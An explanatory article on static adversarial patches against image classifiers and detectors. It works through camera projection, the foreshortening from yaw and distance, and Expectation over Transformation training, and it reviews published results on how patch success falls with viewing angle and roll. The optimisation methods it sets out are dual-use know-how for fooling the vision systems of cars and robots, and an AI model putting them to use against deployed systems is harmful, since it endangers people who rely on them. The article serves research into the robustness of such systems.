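# How Viewing Angle and Distance Limit Static Adversarial Patches

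## What a static adversarial patch is

A static adversarial patch is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition program give a wrong answer. It usually looks like a garish sticker or a small abstract poster. Once someone attaches it to a table, wall or road sign, the pattern stays the same while cameras pass at different angles and distances. Researchers have studied these patches since 2017, partly out of concern for cars and robots that steer by camera.

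### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

The simplest target is an image classifier, a program that takes a photograph and picks one label from a fixed list. For every class $k$ on the list it computes a raw number $z_k$, and a last step called softmax turns these numbers into class scores

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which are all positive and add up to one. The class with the highest score is the answer, and people commonly read the score itself as the program's confidence. Because the scores share a fixed total, a pattern that drives up "toaster" also drives down "banana", even with the banana lying untouched in the middle of the picture.

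Researchers in this field often run tests on ResNet-50, a 50-layer neural network. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced its design, in which shortcuts carry a layer's input past the next few layers. The network's thousand classes come from ImageNet, a collection of hand-labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) puts the collection at 14,197,122 images and describes a thousand-class contest that uses a subset of them.

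Very small changes to an image can make classifiers of this kind give the wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the change to a photograph that would most increase a network's error, and found "hardly perceptible" changes that altered its answer. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different photographs. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) demonstrated one in which each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They argued that networks combine evidence from a great many pixels in a nearly linear way, so tiny changes to every pixel, each in the direction that increases the error, add up to a large change in the result.

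An attacker who works like this has to edit the image after the camera has taken it, which requires electronic access to the system, as Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) point out in *Patch Attack Invariance*. A printed pattern needs no such access because it alters the scene, not the image file. But Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) note in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* that a printed decal must survive printing, illumination and resampling before it reaches the model.

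### The toaster sticker of 2017

Research on adversarial patches began with *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), presented at a workshop of that year's NIPS conference. Brown and colleagues replaced a confined region of a photograph with a conspicuous pattern, and looked for a single pattern that would work whatever the rest of the photograph showed. Others had already fooled classifiers with printed objects, such as spectacle frames and stickers for stop signs, but each of those attacks was made for a particular face or object. *PatchCleanser*, a 2021 paper on defences, credits Brown and colleagues with the first patch attack and mentions one concurrent paper, LaVAN, whose attack was purely digital.

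Brown and colleagues showed a classifier called VGG16 a banana and a notebook on a table, and it gave "banana" a score of 97%. When they put the printed sticker beside them, it gave "toaster" 99%. They had optimised the sticker against five ImageNet classifiers at once, including VGG16 and ResNet-50. As a control, they also pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did far worse, so the sticker does not work simply by looking like a toaster. They suggested that it works because a training photograph may contain several things but carries only one label, so a network learns to pick out the most salient item, and the patch is more salient than any real object. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

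The paper's introduction presents the patch as an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the camera angle. Its appendix includes a sticker for readers to print, with advice to keep it within 20 degrees of upright. This advice is about rotating the sticker in its own plane, like a picture hanging crooked. The paper gives no success rates for viewing it from the side.

Classifiers newer than those of 2017 are still vulnerable to patches. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) attacked four classifiers of a more recent type, which divide the image into a grid of squares and relate every square to every other. Success rates ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%. The test conditions favored the attacker, with only two classes (person and non-person) and patches scaled to between 30 and 60% of the image size. The figures are therefore better read as evidence that the weakness persists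 than as an estimate of how often a sticker in a street would work.

### The attacker picks the pattern, someone else moves the camera

A threat model sets out what an attacker can and cannot do. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes a typical threat model for static patches, in which the attacker generates a flat pattern once, prints it and attaches it to an object. The attacker cannot then adapt the pattern or change it between views, which rules out screens and other displays that change with time. The printed pattern is the same whether a car is fifty metres away or five.

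The attacker also chooses where the patch goes, but whoever drives the car or carries the phone controls where the camera goes. Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020) built their experiments in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None* on this asymmetry: the attacker can optimise and place the patch but "has no control over the pose of the system-under-attack" (its position and orientation). They add that a camera can always be far enough away to make the patch appear arbitrarily small. A well-chosen spot helps the attacker somewhat, since cars approach a road sign along a lane, which limits the likely views. Still, someone who edits image files has a much easier job because the view is already fixed.

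The attacker can prepare for different views only before printing, usually by optimising the pattern for its average success over many simulated poses, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The same pattern has to serve for every view. Yuan and Zhang call the set of viewing conditions under which an installed patch succeeds its *operational envelope*.

### Yaw, pitch, roll and loom

Four terms describe how the view of a flat patch can change. The view changes in this way when someone walks past a poster on the wall of a long corridor, staying two metres from the wall.

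**Yaw** is the poster's rotation out of the image plane about a vertical axis, measured from face-on (0°) to edge-on (90°). When the walker has three and a half metres to go, yaw is about 60°. It falls to zero as the walker draws level with the poster, then grows again on the other side. **Pitch** is the same rotation about a horizontal axis, and would occur if the poster hung high above a doorway. **Roll** is rotation within the image plane, which happens when the poster hangs crooked or the walker's head is tilted. **Loom** is the change in distance, and so in how large the poster appears. The walker is about four metres from the poster with three and a half metres to go, and two metres from it at the nearest point.

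On an ordinary walk, yaw and loom change together. To find out which of them defeats a patch, Lennon and colleagues held the simulated distance constant while they varied the yaw. They argued that pitch is essentially equivalent to yaw for a flat patch whose position in the image varies at random. That seems reasonable, but they did not test pitch separately to confirm it. They also gave examples for cars: driving past a patch at an angle to its surface produces yaw, a pothole that rocks the suspension produces roll, and driving towards the patch produces loom.

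Terminology varies across the field. Yuan and Zhang use "yaw" for the direction the camera points and "azimuth" for the camera's position to one side of the object. In the corridor, turning the viewer's head changes yaw in their sense but only shifts the poster across the field of view. Walking on changes the azimuth, so the viewer sees the poster more nearly edge-on.

### Counting successes

An attack is *targeted* if it counts as successful only when the model outputs one wrong class that the attacker chose beforehand, such as "toaster". It is *untargeted* if any wrong class will do. The attack success rate is the share of test images on which the patch produces the error the attacker wanted. For $N$ test images, write $x_i'$ for image $i$ with the patch in it, $f$ for the classifier and $y_t$ for the target class. Then

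$$\text{targeted success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : f(x_i') = y_t\,\}$$

and for an untargeted attack the condition becomes $f(x_i') \neq y_i$, where $y_i$ is the correct class.

The two conditions can give very different numbers for the same patch. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) found that a set of existing patches cut ResNet-50's accuracy from 82.70% to 60.85%, but it lists an attack success rate of 7.04%. These figures are consistent if most of the extra mistakes were not the ones the patches were designed to cause, since a patch can cause errors just by covering part of an object. A targeted success rate of zero at some angle therefore means only that the patch no longer produces the chosen answer there, and the classifier may still get the picture wrong.

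Untargeted success rates, by contrast, can overstate a patch's effect. Cools and colleagues divide the number of person photographs that the model labels "non-person" by the number of all person photographs, so their rate includes any photographs the model would have mislabeled without a patch. Comparing the patch with a control can correct for this. Shrestha and colleagues, who put decals on vehicle roofs in simulated aerial images, compared each decal with a control of the same size and concluded that most of the raw success against object detectors came from the mere presence of an applied object. After that correction, no detector showed a net effect above 0.026. This problem affects targeted attacks on a thousand-class model much less, because the model labels few photographs "mailbox" by accident.

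Object detectors bring in a further complication, because what counts as an error depends on the task. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, lay out the differences:

| Task | What the model outputs | A typical aim for a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | Class labels for the image as a whole | Make the answer "toaster" |
| Object detection | A class and a bounding box for each object | Make an object's box disappear |
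| Semantic segmentation | A class for every pixel | Make a vehicle's pixels stop counting as vehicle |

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, so a patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Detectors and segmentation models label different parts of the image separately, and Brown and colleagues expected them to find a toaster where the sticker is and get the rest of the scene right. Later attacks on these models therefore tend to aim at hiding something. When Shrestha and colleagues mapped which parts of the image supported the class "vehicle", they found that their decals worked by suppressing the evidence underneath them. A 30% success rate therefore measures different things for a classifier and a detector, and the two rates may not fall off with angle in the same way.

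### Why failure with full access is informative

How much the attacker knows about the model strongly affects all these rates. In a *white-box* setting, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how each change to the pattern would alter the class scores. In a *black-box* setting, the attacker can at most send the model images and see its outputs. The US standards institute NIST (2025) acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, but says the main reason to study them is to test a system against worst-case adversaries.

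Knowing the target classifier makes a large difference in Kumar and Agarwal's figures. Other researchers had optimised the patches against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, and the patches succeeded against those three on 26%, 46% and 58% of images respectively. Against seven classifiers not used in the optimisation, they succeeded on 0.7% to 12%. Commercial products can be even harder to fool. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that published attacks reached 100% against certain functions of commercial sign-recognition systems but did much worse than expected overall, possibly because those systems commonly remember where they have already seen a sign.

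Success in a white-box test is therefore a poor guide to how a patch would perform on a road, but failure is very informative. Lennon et al. and Fendley et al. both ran their pose experiments against a ResNet-50 whose weights they had, and both describe this as the best case for the attacker. If a patch made with that advantage stops working at some angle, an attacker who has to guess at the model is unlikely to do better there.

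Full access to a model lets people search for the best possible pattern under good conditions, but it does not guarantee that anyone has found it. NIST notes that the field has a history of publishing defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against stronger ones. Similarly, a better search might produce a patch that works at an angle that defeats today's patches.

Papers disagree on whether pose is much of an obstacle for patches. Kumar and Agarwal describe patches as "agnostic" to movements such as translation and rotation. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls flat patches "highly susceptible to failure" when a detector views them from several sides, and says this is why research has shifted towards patterns that cover whole three-dimensional objects. Both descriptions may be fair, but for different movements. When Lennon and colleagues optimised patches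 over wider ranges of roll and distance, success across the full range of test poses generally went up, often by a lot. But success still collapsed near sixty degrees of yaw, however wide the range of yaw in training. Better training may therefore repair some of these losses, while others may follow from the way a camera projects a flat surface.

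## How angle and distance shrink a flat pattern in the image

A camera records a flat patch as a group of pixels, which are the classifier's only information about the patch. The patch's size, angle and distance from the camera determine how many pixels it covers and how they are arranged. They also limit how much of the printed detail can appear in the image.

### From the wall to the image

The derivation starts with a pinhole camera, an idealised camera in which all light passes through a single point. *Pinhole Image Formation and linear perspective*, a textbook chapter, works out where a point in the scene lands in the image by using similar triangles. Put the pinhole at the origin with the camera looking along the $Z$ axis, so that a point in the scene has coordinates $(X, Y, Z)$ and $Z$ is its depth. Then imagine an image plane at a distance $f$ in front of the pinhole. The ray from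 the point to the pinhole forms a large triangle of height $Y$ and base $Z$, and a small one of height $y'$ and base $f$. The triangles have the same proportions, so $y'/f = Y/Z$. The same holds horizontally, which gives

$$x' = f\,\frac{X}{Z}, \qquad y' = f\,\frac{Y}{Z}.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes distant things look small. Here $f$ is the focal length, and if it is in pixels, so are $x'$ and $y'$. For an image $w$ pixels wide, the chapter's field-of-view formula rearranges to $f = w / (2\tan(\text{FOV}/2))$.

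The next step is to move the patch. Lennon and colleagues treat a change of view as a rigid motion, which turns and shifts the patch relative to the camera without bending or stretching it. If $P_0$ is a point on the patch at the start, in the camera's coordinates, its later position is

$$P_t = \mathbf{R}P_0 + \mathbf{T},$$

where $\mathbf{R}$ is a rotation matrix and $\mathbf{T}$ is a shift. The equation is the same whether the patch moved or the camera did.

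In a general scene, predicting where a pixel will go requires the depth of the point behind it. A flat patch is easier, because all its points satisfy $\mathbf{n}^\top P_0 = h$, where $\mathbf{n}$ is the direction perpendicular to the patch and $h$ is the distance from the camera to the patch's plane. The quantity $\mathbf{n}^\top P_0/h$ is therefore 1 everywhere on the patch, and multiplying $\mathbf{T}$ by it changes nothing:

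$$P_t = \mathbf{R}P_0 + \mathbf{T}\,\frac{\mathbf{n}^\top P_0}{h} = \left(\mathbf{R} + \frac{\mathbf{T}\mathbf{n}^\top}{h}\right)P_0.$$

So one 3 × 3 matrix moves every point of the patch. A point's position in the image depends only on the ratios between its coordinates, so the same matrix, converted to pixel coordinates, also maps the old image of the patch to the new one. This kind of map between two views of a plane is called a *homography*. Lennon and colleagues warp their patches with homographies before inserting them into photographs.

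For yaw the matrix is simple. Take a face-on patch at distance $d$, centred in the view, and turn it by an angle $\psi$ about its own vertical centre line. In the camera's coordinates this is a rotation about the pinhole, followed by a shift $\mathbf{T} = (-d\sin\psi,\ 0,\ d(1-\cos\psi))$ that puts the patch's centre back where it was. With pixels counted from the middle of the image, the homography is

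$$\begin{bmatrix}\cos\psi & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ -\sin\psi/f & 0 & 1\end{bmatrix}$$

and a pixel at $(x_0, y_0)$ moves to

$$x_t = \frac{x_0\cos\psi}{1 - x_0\sin\psi/f}, \qquad y_t = \frac{y_0}{1 - x_0\sin\psi/f}.$$

The $\cos\psi$ narrows the patch, an effect called foreshortening. The denominator makes the nearer edge taller than the farther one, as with a door standing ajar. If the patch is small compared with its distance, the denominator stays close to 1, and a square patch of side $s$ has approximately

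$$\text{height} \approx \frac{fs}{d}, \qquad \text{width} \approx \frac{fs\cos\psi}{d}, \qquad \text{area} \approx \frac{f^2s^2\cos\psi}{d^2}.$$

The area is therefore proportional to the cosine of the yaw and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. In the simulated aerial images of Shrestha and colleagues, the median visible area of a vehicle falls from 5,455 pixels at an altitude of 20 metres to 694 at 60 metres, a factor of 7.9. This roughly agrees with the factor of 9 that the formula predicts when the distance triples. An exact match would be surprising, since vehicles are not flat and the images mix many viewing angles.

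### A patch 55 pixels wide

Lennon and colleagues used a camera with a 60° field of view and ran their yaw tests at a distance of 7. ResNet-50 usually takes an image 224 pixels wide, which gives a focal length of $f = 112/\tan 30° \approx 194$ pixels. The distance of 7 has no real-world scale. *Do Adaptive Active Attacks Pose Greater Risk Than Static Attacks?* (Drenkow, Lennon and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with the same field of view, explains that its "metres" are a convenience unit internal to PyTorch3D, the rendering library.

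To make the arithmetic concrete, suppose the patch has a side of 2 in those units. A larger or smaller patch would change the pixel counts below but not their proportions.

| Yaw | Height × width (pixels) | Area (pixels) | Face-on distance with the same area | Height × width at that distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 55 × 55 | 3,070 | 7.0 | 55 × 55 |
| 45° | 55 × 39 | 2,170 | 8.3 | 47 × 47 |
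| 60° | 55 × 28 | 1,540 | 9.9 | 39 × 39 |
| 70° | 55 × 19 | 1,050 | 12.0 | 32 × 32 |
| 80° | 55 × 10 | 530 | 16.8 | 23 × 23 |

Even face-on, this patch covers only about 6% of the picture. At 60° it covers 3%, and at 80° about 1%.

The small-patch approximation works well here. At 60° it gives a width of 27.7 pixels, while the exact formula gives 28.1. The exact formula also gives a near edge 63 pixels tall and a far edge 49 pixels tall, a visible difference that has little effect on the pixel count.

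The patch's position in the view could matter more. The cosine formula assumes that the camera points at the patch. For a patch off to one side, the narrowing depends on the angle between the patch and the line of sight to it. A patch with 60° of yaw keeps about 82% of its face-on width when placed 20° to one side of the camera's axis, but only 18% when placed 20° to the other. In a test that moved the patch in three dimensions, "60° of yaw" would therefore cover a wide range of actual narrowing. Lennon and colleagues randomised the patch's position, but they describe inserting it into the photograph as a two-dimensional step after the projection. If so, the position has no effect on the narrowing, and the figures in the table apply wherever the patch is placed.

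### Trading angle for distance

The last two columns of the table answer a simple question: how far away would a face-on patch have to be to cover as few pixels as the yawed one? If that distance is $D$, setting the two areas equal gives

$$\frac{f^2s^2}{D^2} = \frac{f^2s^2\cos\psi}{d^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad D = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\cos\psi}}.$$

Turning the patch to 60° removes as many pixels as moving it from a distance of 7 to 9.9, and turning it to 70° removes as many as moving it to 12. Testing a face-on patch at the matching distance can therefore show whether pixel loss is enough to explain a failure at some angle. If the face-on patch still works at 9.9, pixel loss cannot be the whole reason a patch fails at 60°.

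When a camera moves past a patch, the losses from angle and distance multiply. The walker in the corridor, who passes two metres from a poster, is $2/\cos\psi$ metres from it at viewing angle $\psi$. If the walker keeps the camera pointed at the poster, its area in the image is $\cos^3\psi$ times its area at the nearest point. At 60°, the poster appears half as tall and a quarter as wide as it does at the nearest point, so it covers an eighth of the area.

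Under the projection formula, 60° of yaw halves a flat patch's width at any distance. Over the range of 2 to 20 units used by Drenkow and colleagues, the assumed patch shrinks from 194 pixels tall to 19, and at 20 units 60° of yaw would still cut its width from 19 pixels to 10. Drenkow and colleagues remark that roll, yaw and pitch become negligible at sufficient distances. This is true of the difference between the patch's near and far edges, which fades with distance, but not of foreshortening. The remark may also hold in practice for a car approaching a sign that faces down the road, because from far away the sign is almost straight ahead.

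### Equal areas can hold different detail

A patch of 55 × 28 pixels and one of 39 × 39 have about the same area, but they preserve different parts of the pattern because of the order in which a camera forms an image. *ASIFT* (Yu and Morel, 2011) models this process as starting from an ideal front view with unlimited detail. The camera's position shifts and warps this view, the optics blur it, and the sensor records the result at regularly spaced points. The warp therefore squeezes the pattern before the blur and the pixel grid are applied, and these stay the same size.

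Yu and Morel also use the small-patch approximation to split the warp into simpler parts. One is a zoom, which shrinks the pattern equally in all directions, as extra distance does. Another is a tilt, which compresses the pattern along one direction only, by a factor of $t = 1/\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the camera's axis and the perpendicular to the surface. For yaw, that direction is horizontal, and $t$ is 2 at 60°, 2.9 at 70° and 5.8 at 80°.

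A camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of dark and light stripes; with fewer, the pair blurs into an even grey or produces a false pattern. Face-on at distance 7, the 55-pixel patch can show about 28 pairs in either direction. At 60° of yaw, it can still show 28 pairs of horizontal stripes but only 14 pairs of vertical ones. Moving the face-on patch back to 9.9 leaves about 20 pairs in either direction. Compared with this increase in distance, the yaw removes more detail across the patch's width but none along its height.

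Unlike distance, yaw also changes the pattern's proportions. At 60°, a printed circle appears as an ellipse twice as tall as it is wide. A classifier that responds to a certain shape may respond less to the squeezed version, even when the image has enough pixels to show it clearly.

Shrestha and colleagues measure the loss of detail with the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}.$$

Here $R$ (unrelated to the rotation matrix) is the number of *texels*, or cells of the digital design, across the patch, $s$ is the patch's side in metres, and $g$ is the width of surface that one image pixel covers. The ratio $\rho$ is therefore the number of texels per image pixel, counted along one side. Their example has $R = 256$, $s = 2.0$ m and $g = 0.056$ m per pixel, which gives $\rho = 7.17$. With their camera, whose focal length is about 711 pixels, this corresponds to a distance of roughly 40 metres.

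In that example, a design of 256 × 256 texels covers about 36 × 36 pixels, so each pixel averages some 51 texels. By the two-pixel rule, a pair of stripes must be at least 11 cm wide for the camera to resolve it, although a single texel is less than 8 mm wide. Shrestha and colleagues therefore blur the design during optimisation, by an amount that depends on $\rho$, so that the optimisation does not rely on detail the camera cannot record.

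Their formula has a single value of $g$ because they designed the decal for a camera almost directly overhead. A yawed patch needs two. Up and down the patch, one pixel covers $g = d/f$ as before, but across it one pixel covers $d/(f\cos\psi)$. The ratio along the narrowed axis is then

$$\rho_{\text{across}} = \frac{\rho}{\cos\psi}.$$

With the same numbers, the ratio along the foreshortened axis grows from 7.2 face-on to 14.3 at 60°, 21 at 70° and 41 at 80°, while the ratio along the other axis stays at 7.2.

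Simulations have to reproduce this uneven loss of detail. A renderer that blurs equally in all directions either leaves false patterns across the patch or removes vertical detail that a real camera would keep. Yu and Morel blur only along the compressed direction before they subsample, using a Gaussian with a standard deviation of $0.8\sqrt{t^2-1}$ pixels, which is about 1.4 pixels at 60° and 4.5 at 80°. A simulated success rate at a steep angle therefore depends partly on how the software resamples the patch.

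### The cosine has no cliff at sixty degrees

As the viewing angle increases, the patch shrinks smoothly in the image, losing half its area by 60° and becoming edge-on at 90°. In the worked example, it loses about half a pixel of width per degree at 30°, 0.84 at 60° and 0.95 at 80°. Lennon and colleagues attribute the collapse in success near 60° to severe foreshortening. Foreshortening is severe at that angle, but the formula has no abrupt change there.

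The compression $1/\cos\psi$ climbs increasingly steeply with angle, which can make a gradual decline look abrupt on a graph whose axis is in degrees. Yu and Morel account for this by simulating views whose compression grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ at each step, which puts the angles at 0°, 45°, 60°, 69°, 76° and 80°. The first 45 degrees compress the pattern by the same factor as the nine degrees after 60°. Shrestha and colleagues likewise sample viewing angles every 10° up to 30° and every 5° from there to 70°, because foreshortening changes faster at steep angles.

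This explains only part of the steepness. If success fell by a similar amount with each equal step in compression, patches would lose as much by 45° as they lose between 60° and 69°. A patch that works well at 45° but hardly at all at 70° must have crossed some threshold that the cosine does not account for.

Software that matches points between photographs shows that such a threshold can come from the program that reads the image. SIFT, a standard matching method, handles shifts, rotations and changes of scale but has no specific mechanism for tilt. Yu and Morel report that it hardly works beyond a tilt of 2, which corresponds to a 60° viewing angle when the other photograph is taken face-on. Their own method, ASIFT, generates tilted versions of both images and runs SIFT on all of them. Given a magazine photographed face-on and at 80°, ASIFT found 349 matching points and SIFT found none.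 Both programs used the same two photographs, so the 80° view still contained enough information for matching, but SIFT could not use it. *Feature Point Extraction for Extra-Affine Image* (2025) describes a newer method that also works up to 80°, with precision that falls very slowly as the angle grows.

SIFT and adversarial patches probably both start to fail near 60° by coincidence, since matching points and fooling a classifier are very different tasks. The magazine must also have covered far more pixels than the assumed patch, because 349 points could hardly fit into a strip ten pixels wide. The comparison rules out 60° as a general limit on what a camera can record from a flat surface, but it doesn't show whether a strip 19 pixels wide can carry enough of a pattern to control a classifier's output.

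The classifier's answer is the top-scoring class, which creates a threshold. As the patch gradually narrows in the image, the target class's score may also fall gradually, but the answer changes as soon as another class scores higher. If this happens at similar angles in most test photographs, the success rate drops sharply. Training also matters, because a patch optimised only for front views was not trained to work when it appears at half its width.

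Roll, by comparison, leaves the patch's sides and area unchanged, apart from slight blurring as the pattern falls differently on the pixel grid. The 55-pixel patch still covers about 3,070 pixels at any roll angle. Yet patches that Lennon and colleagues optimised only in the upright position failed almost as soon as they were turned. Lost resolution cannot explain those failures, so they must come from how the classifier responds to a rotated pattern, which is a problem that optimisation can try to address.

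## Training a patch over a range of poses

A patch trained only on upright views may well fail when turned slightly. The obvious remedy is to train it on many poses, which researchers usually do with Expectation over Transformation (EoT).

### From one view to many

In the simplest targeted attack, the attacker starts from an image $x$ and looks for a slightly altered version $x'$ with the highest possible $\log P(y_t \mid x')$, the logarithm of the score for the target class $y_t$. The result suits one view and often stops working after a small change of angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EoT to solve this problem. They put a random transformation $t$ between the image and the classifier, drew it from a distribution $T$ of their choosing, and maximised the average:

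$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big]$$

They also kept $t(x')$ close to $t(x)$ on average, so that people would still recognise the original. The transformation $t$ can be a simple rotation or a full 3D rendering, as long as the attacker can calculate how each pixel of the final picture depends on the pattern.

They tried this on 1,000 photographs, with a random target class and 1,000 random transformations for each, including rotations of up to 22.5° in either direction. On average, the classifier gave the target class 96.4% of the time. They also 3D-printed a turtle with a pattern meant to make the classifier label it a rifle. In 100 photographs taken from many angles, the classifier answered "rifle" 82 times and "turtle" twice.

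Viewing angle limits a flat patch more than it limits the turtle, which has pattern all over it. As a camera moves around the turtle, it loses sight of one part of the pattern and gains another. A flat patch has no pattern on its other sides to make up for foreshortening.

Athalye and colleagues note that EoT gives no guarantee for views outside the chosen distribution. It can also fail inside the distribution if the transformations are too drastic. Their example is a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value, which no pattern could survive. They add that a wider distribution generally requires larger changes to the image. A patch attacker cannot compensate by allowing larger changes, because every part of the patch can already be any printable colour. Training over a wider range of poses may therefore make a patch less successful at its best angle.

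### The patch objective

To turn EoT into a method for patches, Brown and colleagues dropped the requirement that the image stay close to the original and averaged over photographs as well:

$$\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,l,\,x}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, t, l, x))\big]$$

Here $A$ applies the transformation $t$ to the patch $p$ and pastes the result at location $l$ in photograph $x$, with $t$, $l$ and $x$ drawn at random. Averaging over photographs lets one sticker work against many backgrounds. Lennon and colleagues replaced the flat rotations and scalings with rotations and shifts in three dimensions, so that the average could include yaw. The same idea works for untargeted attacks. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes traffic-sign patches that minimise the average score of the sign's correct class.

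At each step of the optimisation, the computer picks a batch of photographs and a random pose for each, pastes in the transformed patch and runs the classifier. Because it has the classifier's weights, it can calculate which small changes to the pattern would raise the target's score in each picture. It maps these changes back through each pose to the flat, upright pattern, averages them and adjusts the pattern slightly. Lennon and colleagues used 200 batches of 32 images, or 6,400 views per patch. If those views cover the whole circle of roll, there are only about 18 per degree.

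Averaging the logarithms of the scores, as the formula does, favours patterns that do not fail badly at any pose, whereas averaging the scores themselves can favour a pattern that fails at a difficult pose. Suppose one pattern gives the target class a score of 0.98 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.45 from both. The first has the higher average score (0.495 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average logarithm (−0.80 against −2.31). Both Fendley and colleagues and Lennon and colleagues write their objectives without the logarithm. This may be only a difference in notation, since the loss that Fendley and colleagues give for their semi-transparent patches is cross-entropy, which is the negative of the same logarithm.

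Neither average is the same as the success rate. A score of 0.45 counts as a success if the other classes share the remaining 0.55 fairly evenly, but not if one of them has 0.50.

### Training range, test range and worst case

The attacker chooses the *training range*, the interval of angles or distances that the optimisation samples. The *test range* is the interval over which someone later measures the patch's success. Fendley and colleagues trained on a limited range and tested on the full range because an attacker does not control where the camera goes.

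Published training ranges are often narrow. Cools and colleagues rotated their patches by up to 20° either way and imitated changes of viewing angle with random shears, which slant a square into a parallelogram but, unlike yaw, leave its area unchanged. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), a paper on traffic-light detectors, used a range of 10° either way for roll and only 5° for yaw and pitch. If a patch from either paper failed at 45° of yaw, that would be weak evidence that no patch could work there, because the optimisation never included such views.

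A patch with a good average success rate can also fail at some poses. In *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) measured this effect for changes to whole images, using photographs of 32 × 32 pixels. They tested six versions of each photograph: the original, two flips, two adjustments of tone and a crop. With EoT, their attack fooled one network on 85% of all versions, but on all six versions of the same photograph only 56% of the time. If failures had been independent, the second figure would have been about 38%, so some photographs must have been harder than others.

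EoT gives every type of transformation equal weight. When Wang and colleagues gave more weight to the type on which the attack was doing worst, the share of photographs with six successes rose from 56% to 60%, and average success over all versions did not fall. It is unclear whether patches would benefit in the same way. Lennon and colleagues considered only average success and left the worst case to future work.

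Worst-case success over yaw is informative only for a limited range of angles. A flat patch is edge-on and invisible at 90°, so every pattern has a worst-case success of zero if the range includes that angle. *AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses an objective somewhere between the average and the worst case. It averages over yaw from −90° to 90°, but its loss counts only views in which the detector's confidence is below a set threshold. Once a view reaches the threshold, it no longer influences the optimisation, which leaves more room for improving the others.

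### Mean attack success over a range

To compare patches with different training ranges, Lennon and colleagues defined the *mean Attack Success over Transformations*, or mAST:

$$\text{mAST}_\phi = \frac{\bar S_1 + \dots + \bar S_n}{n}, \qquad \bar S_c = \frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b S_c(\phi)\, d\phi$$

In this formula, $\phi$ is the quantity that varies, such as the roll angle, and the test range runs from $a$ to $b$. The patch for target class $c$ has a success rate of $S_c(\phi)$ at $\phi$, and $\bar S_c$ is the average of that rate over the test range. The mAST is the mean of these averages over all $n$ target classes and lies between 0 and 1.

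In an invented example, two patches are tested at roll angles from −180° to 180°. The "toaster" patch succeeds on 90% of images within 40° of upright and on none beyond that, so its average success rate is $0.9 \times 80/360 = 0.20$. The "mailbox" patch succeeds on 40% of images at every angle, so its average is 0.40. Their mAST is 0.30.

If the test covers only the 40° on either side of upright, the averages become 0.90 and 0.40, and the mAST rises to 0.65. The toaster patch now scores better than the other patch, so an mAST is hard to interpret without its test range. It also doesn't show how success is distributed across that range. A patch that always works in 40% of the range and never in the rest gets the same score as one that works 40% of the time everywhere.

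### Two experiments on roll

Roll is a good test of EoT because it changes the pattern's orientation but hardly affects how much of it the camera records. Fendley and colleagues chose 100 random ImageNet classes as targets and optimised patches for each against ResNet-50. They kept the patch's scale fixed and widened the training range of roll in steps of π/5, or 36°. They then tested each patch over the full circle, on 512 images not used in the optimisation.

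Patches trained over a wider range of poses were less effective at their peak but more effective on average. Fendley and colleagues called this a "jack-of-all-trades, master-of-none" result, since a patch that has to work at every angle is less effective at its best angle than one optimised for that angle alone.

A year later, Lennon and colleagues ran a similar experiment with the same network and 15 target classes. They picked these classes after preliminary tests, taking five each from groups with high, medium and low success. Each measurement used 320 images. The mAST over the full circle was:

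| Training range of roll | Five best classes | Middle five | Five worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0° | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| ±45° | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| ±90° | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| ±180° | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.02 |

For the best classes, including roll in training recovered most of the success lost to rotation. Patches trained without roll succeeded close to 100% of the time when upright, but their success fell sharply after a small rotation. Their average over all angles was 8%, equivalent to perfect success over a band 29° wide and none elsewhere. When training covered the full circle, the same classes averaged 81%.

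The paper gives the test angles as "60° intervals", which is probably a typo for 60 intervals, the number used in the yaw and distance tests. If the angles had been 60° apart, near-perfect success at the upright angle would have been enough to give a score of at least 0.14.

The ±45° row also implies considerable success outside the training range, which covers only a quarter of the circle. A patch that always worked inside that quarter and never outside it would score 0.25. To reach 0.49, the best patches must have succeeded on average at least 32% of the time at angles not used in training. The same calculation for ±90° gives at least 30%. EoT guarantees nothing at those angles, but some of the benefit carried over, possibly because these patterns contain several features of the target in different orientations. That would fit Lennon and colleagues' observation that success has several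 peaks around the circle, but they did not test this explanation.

In the middle group, widening the training range from ±90° to ±180° brought no further gain, and the ±180° patches succeeded on roughly 40 to 80% of images, depending on the angle. The worst classes never scored above 0.04. Pose cannot be the main problem for them, because a patch that worked well over even a quarter of the circle would have scored much higher. Some target classes are hard to produce with a patch, and these results don't show why.

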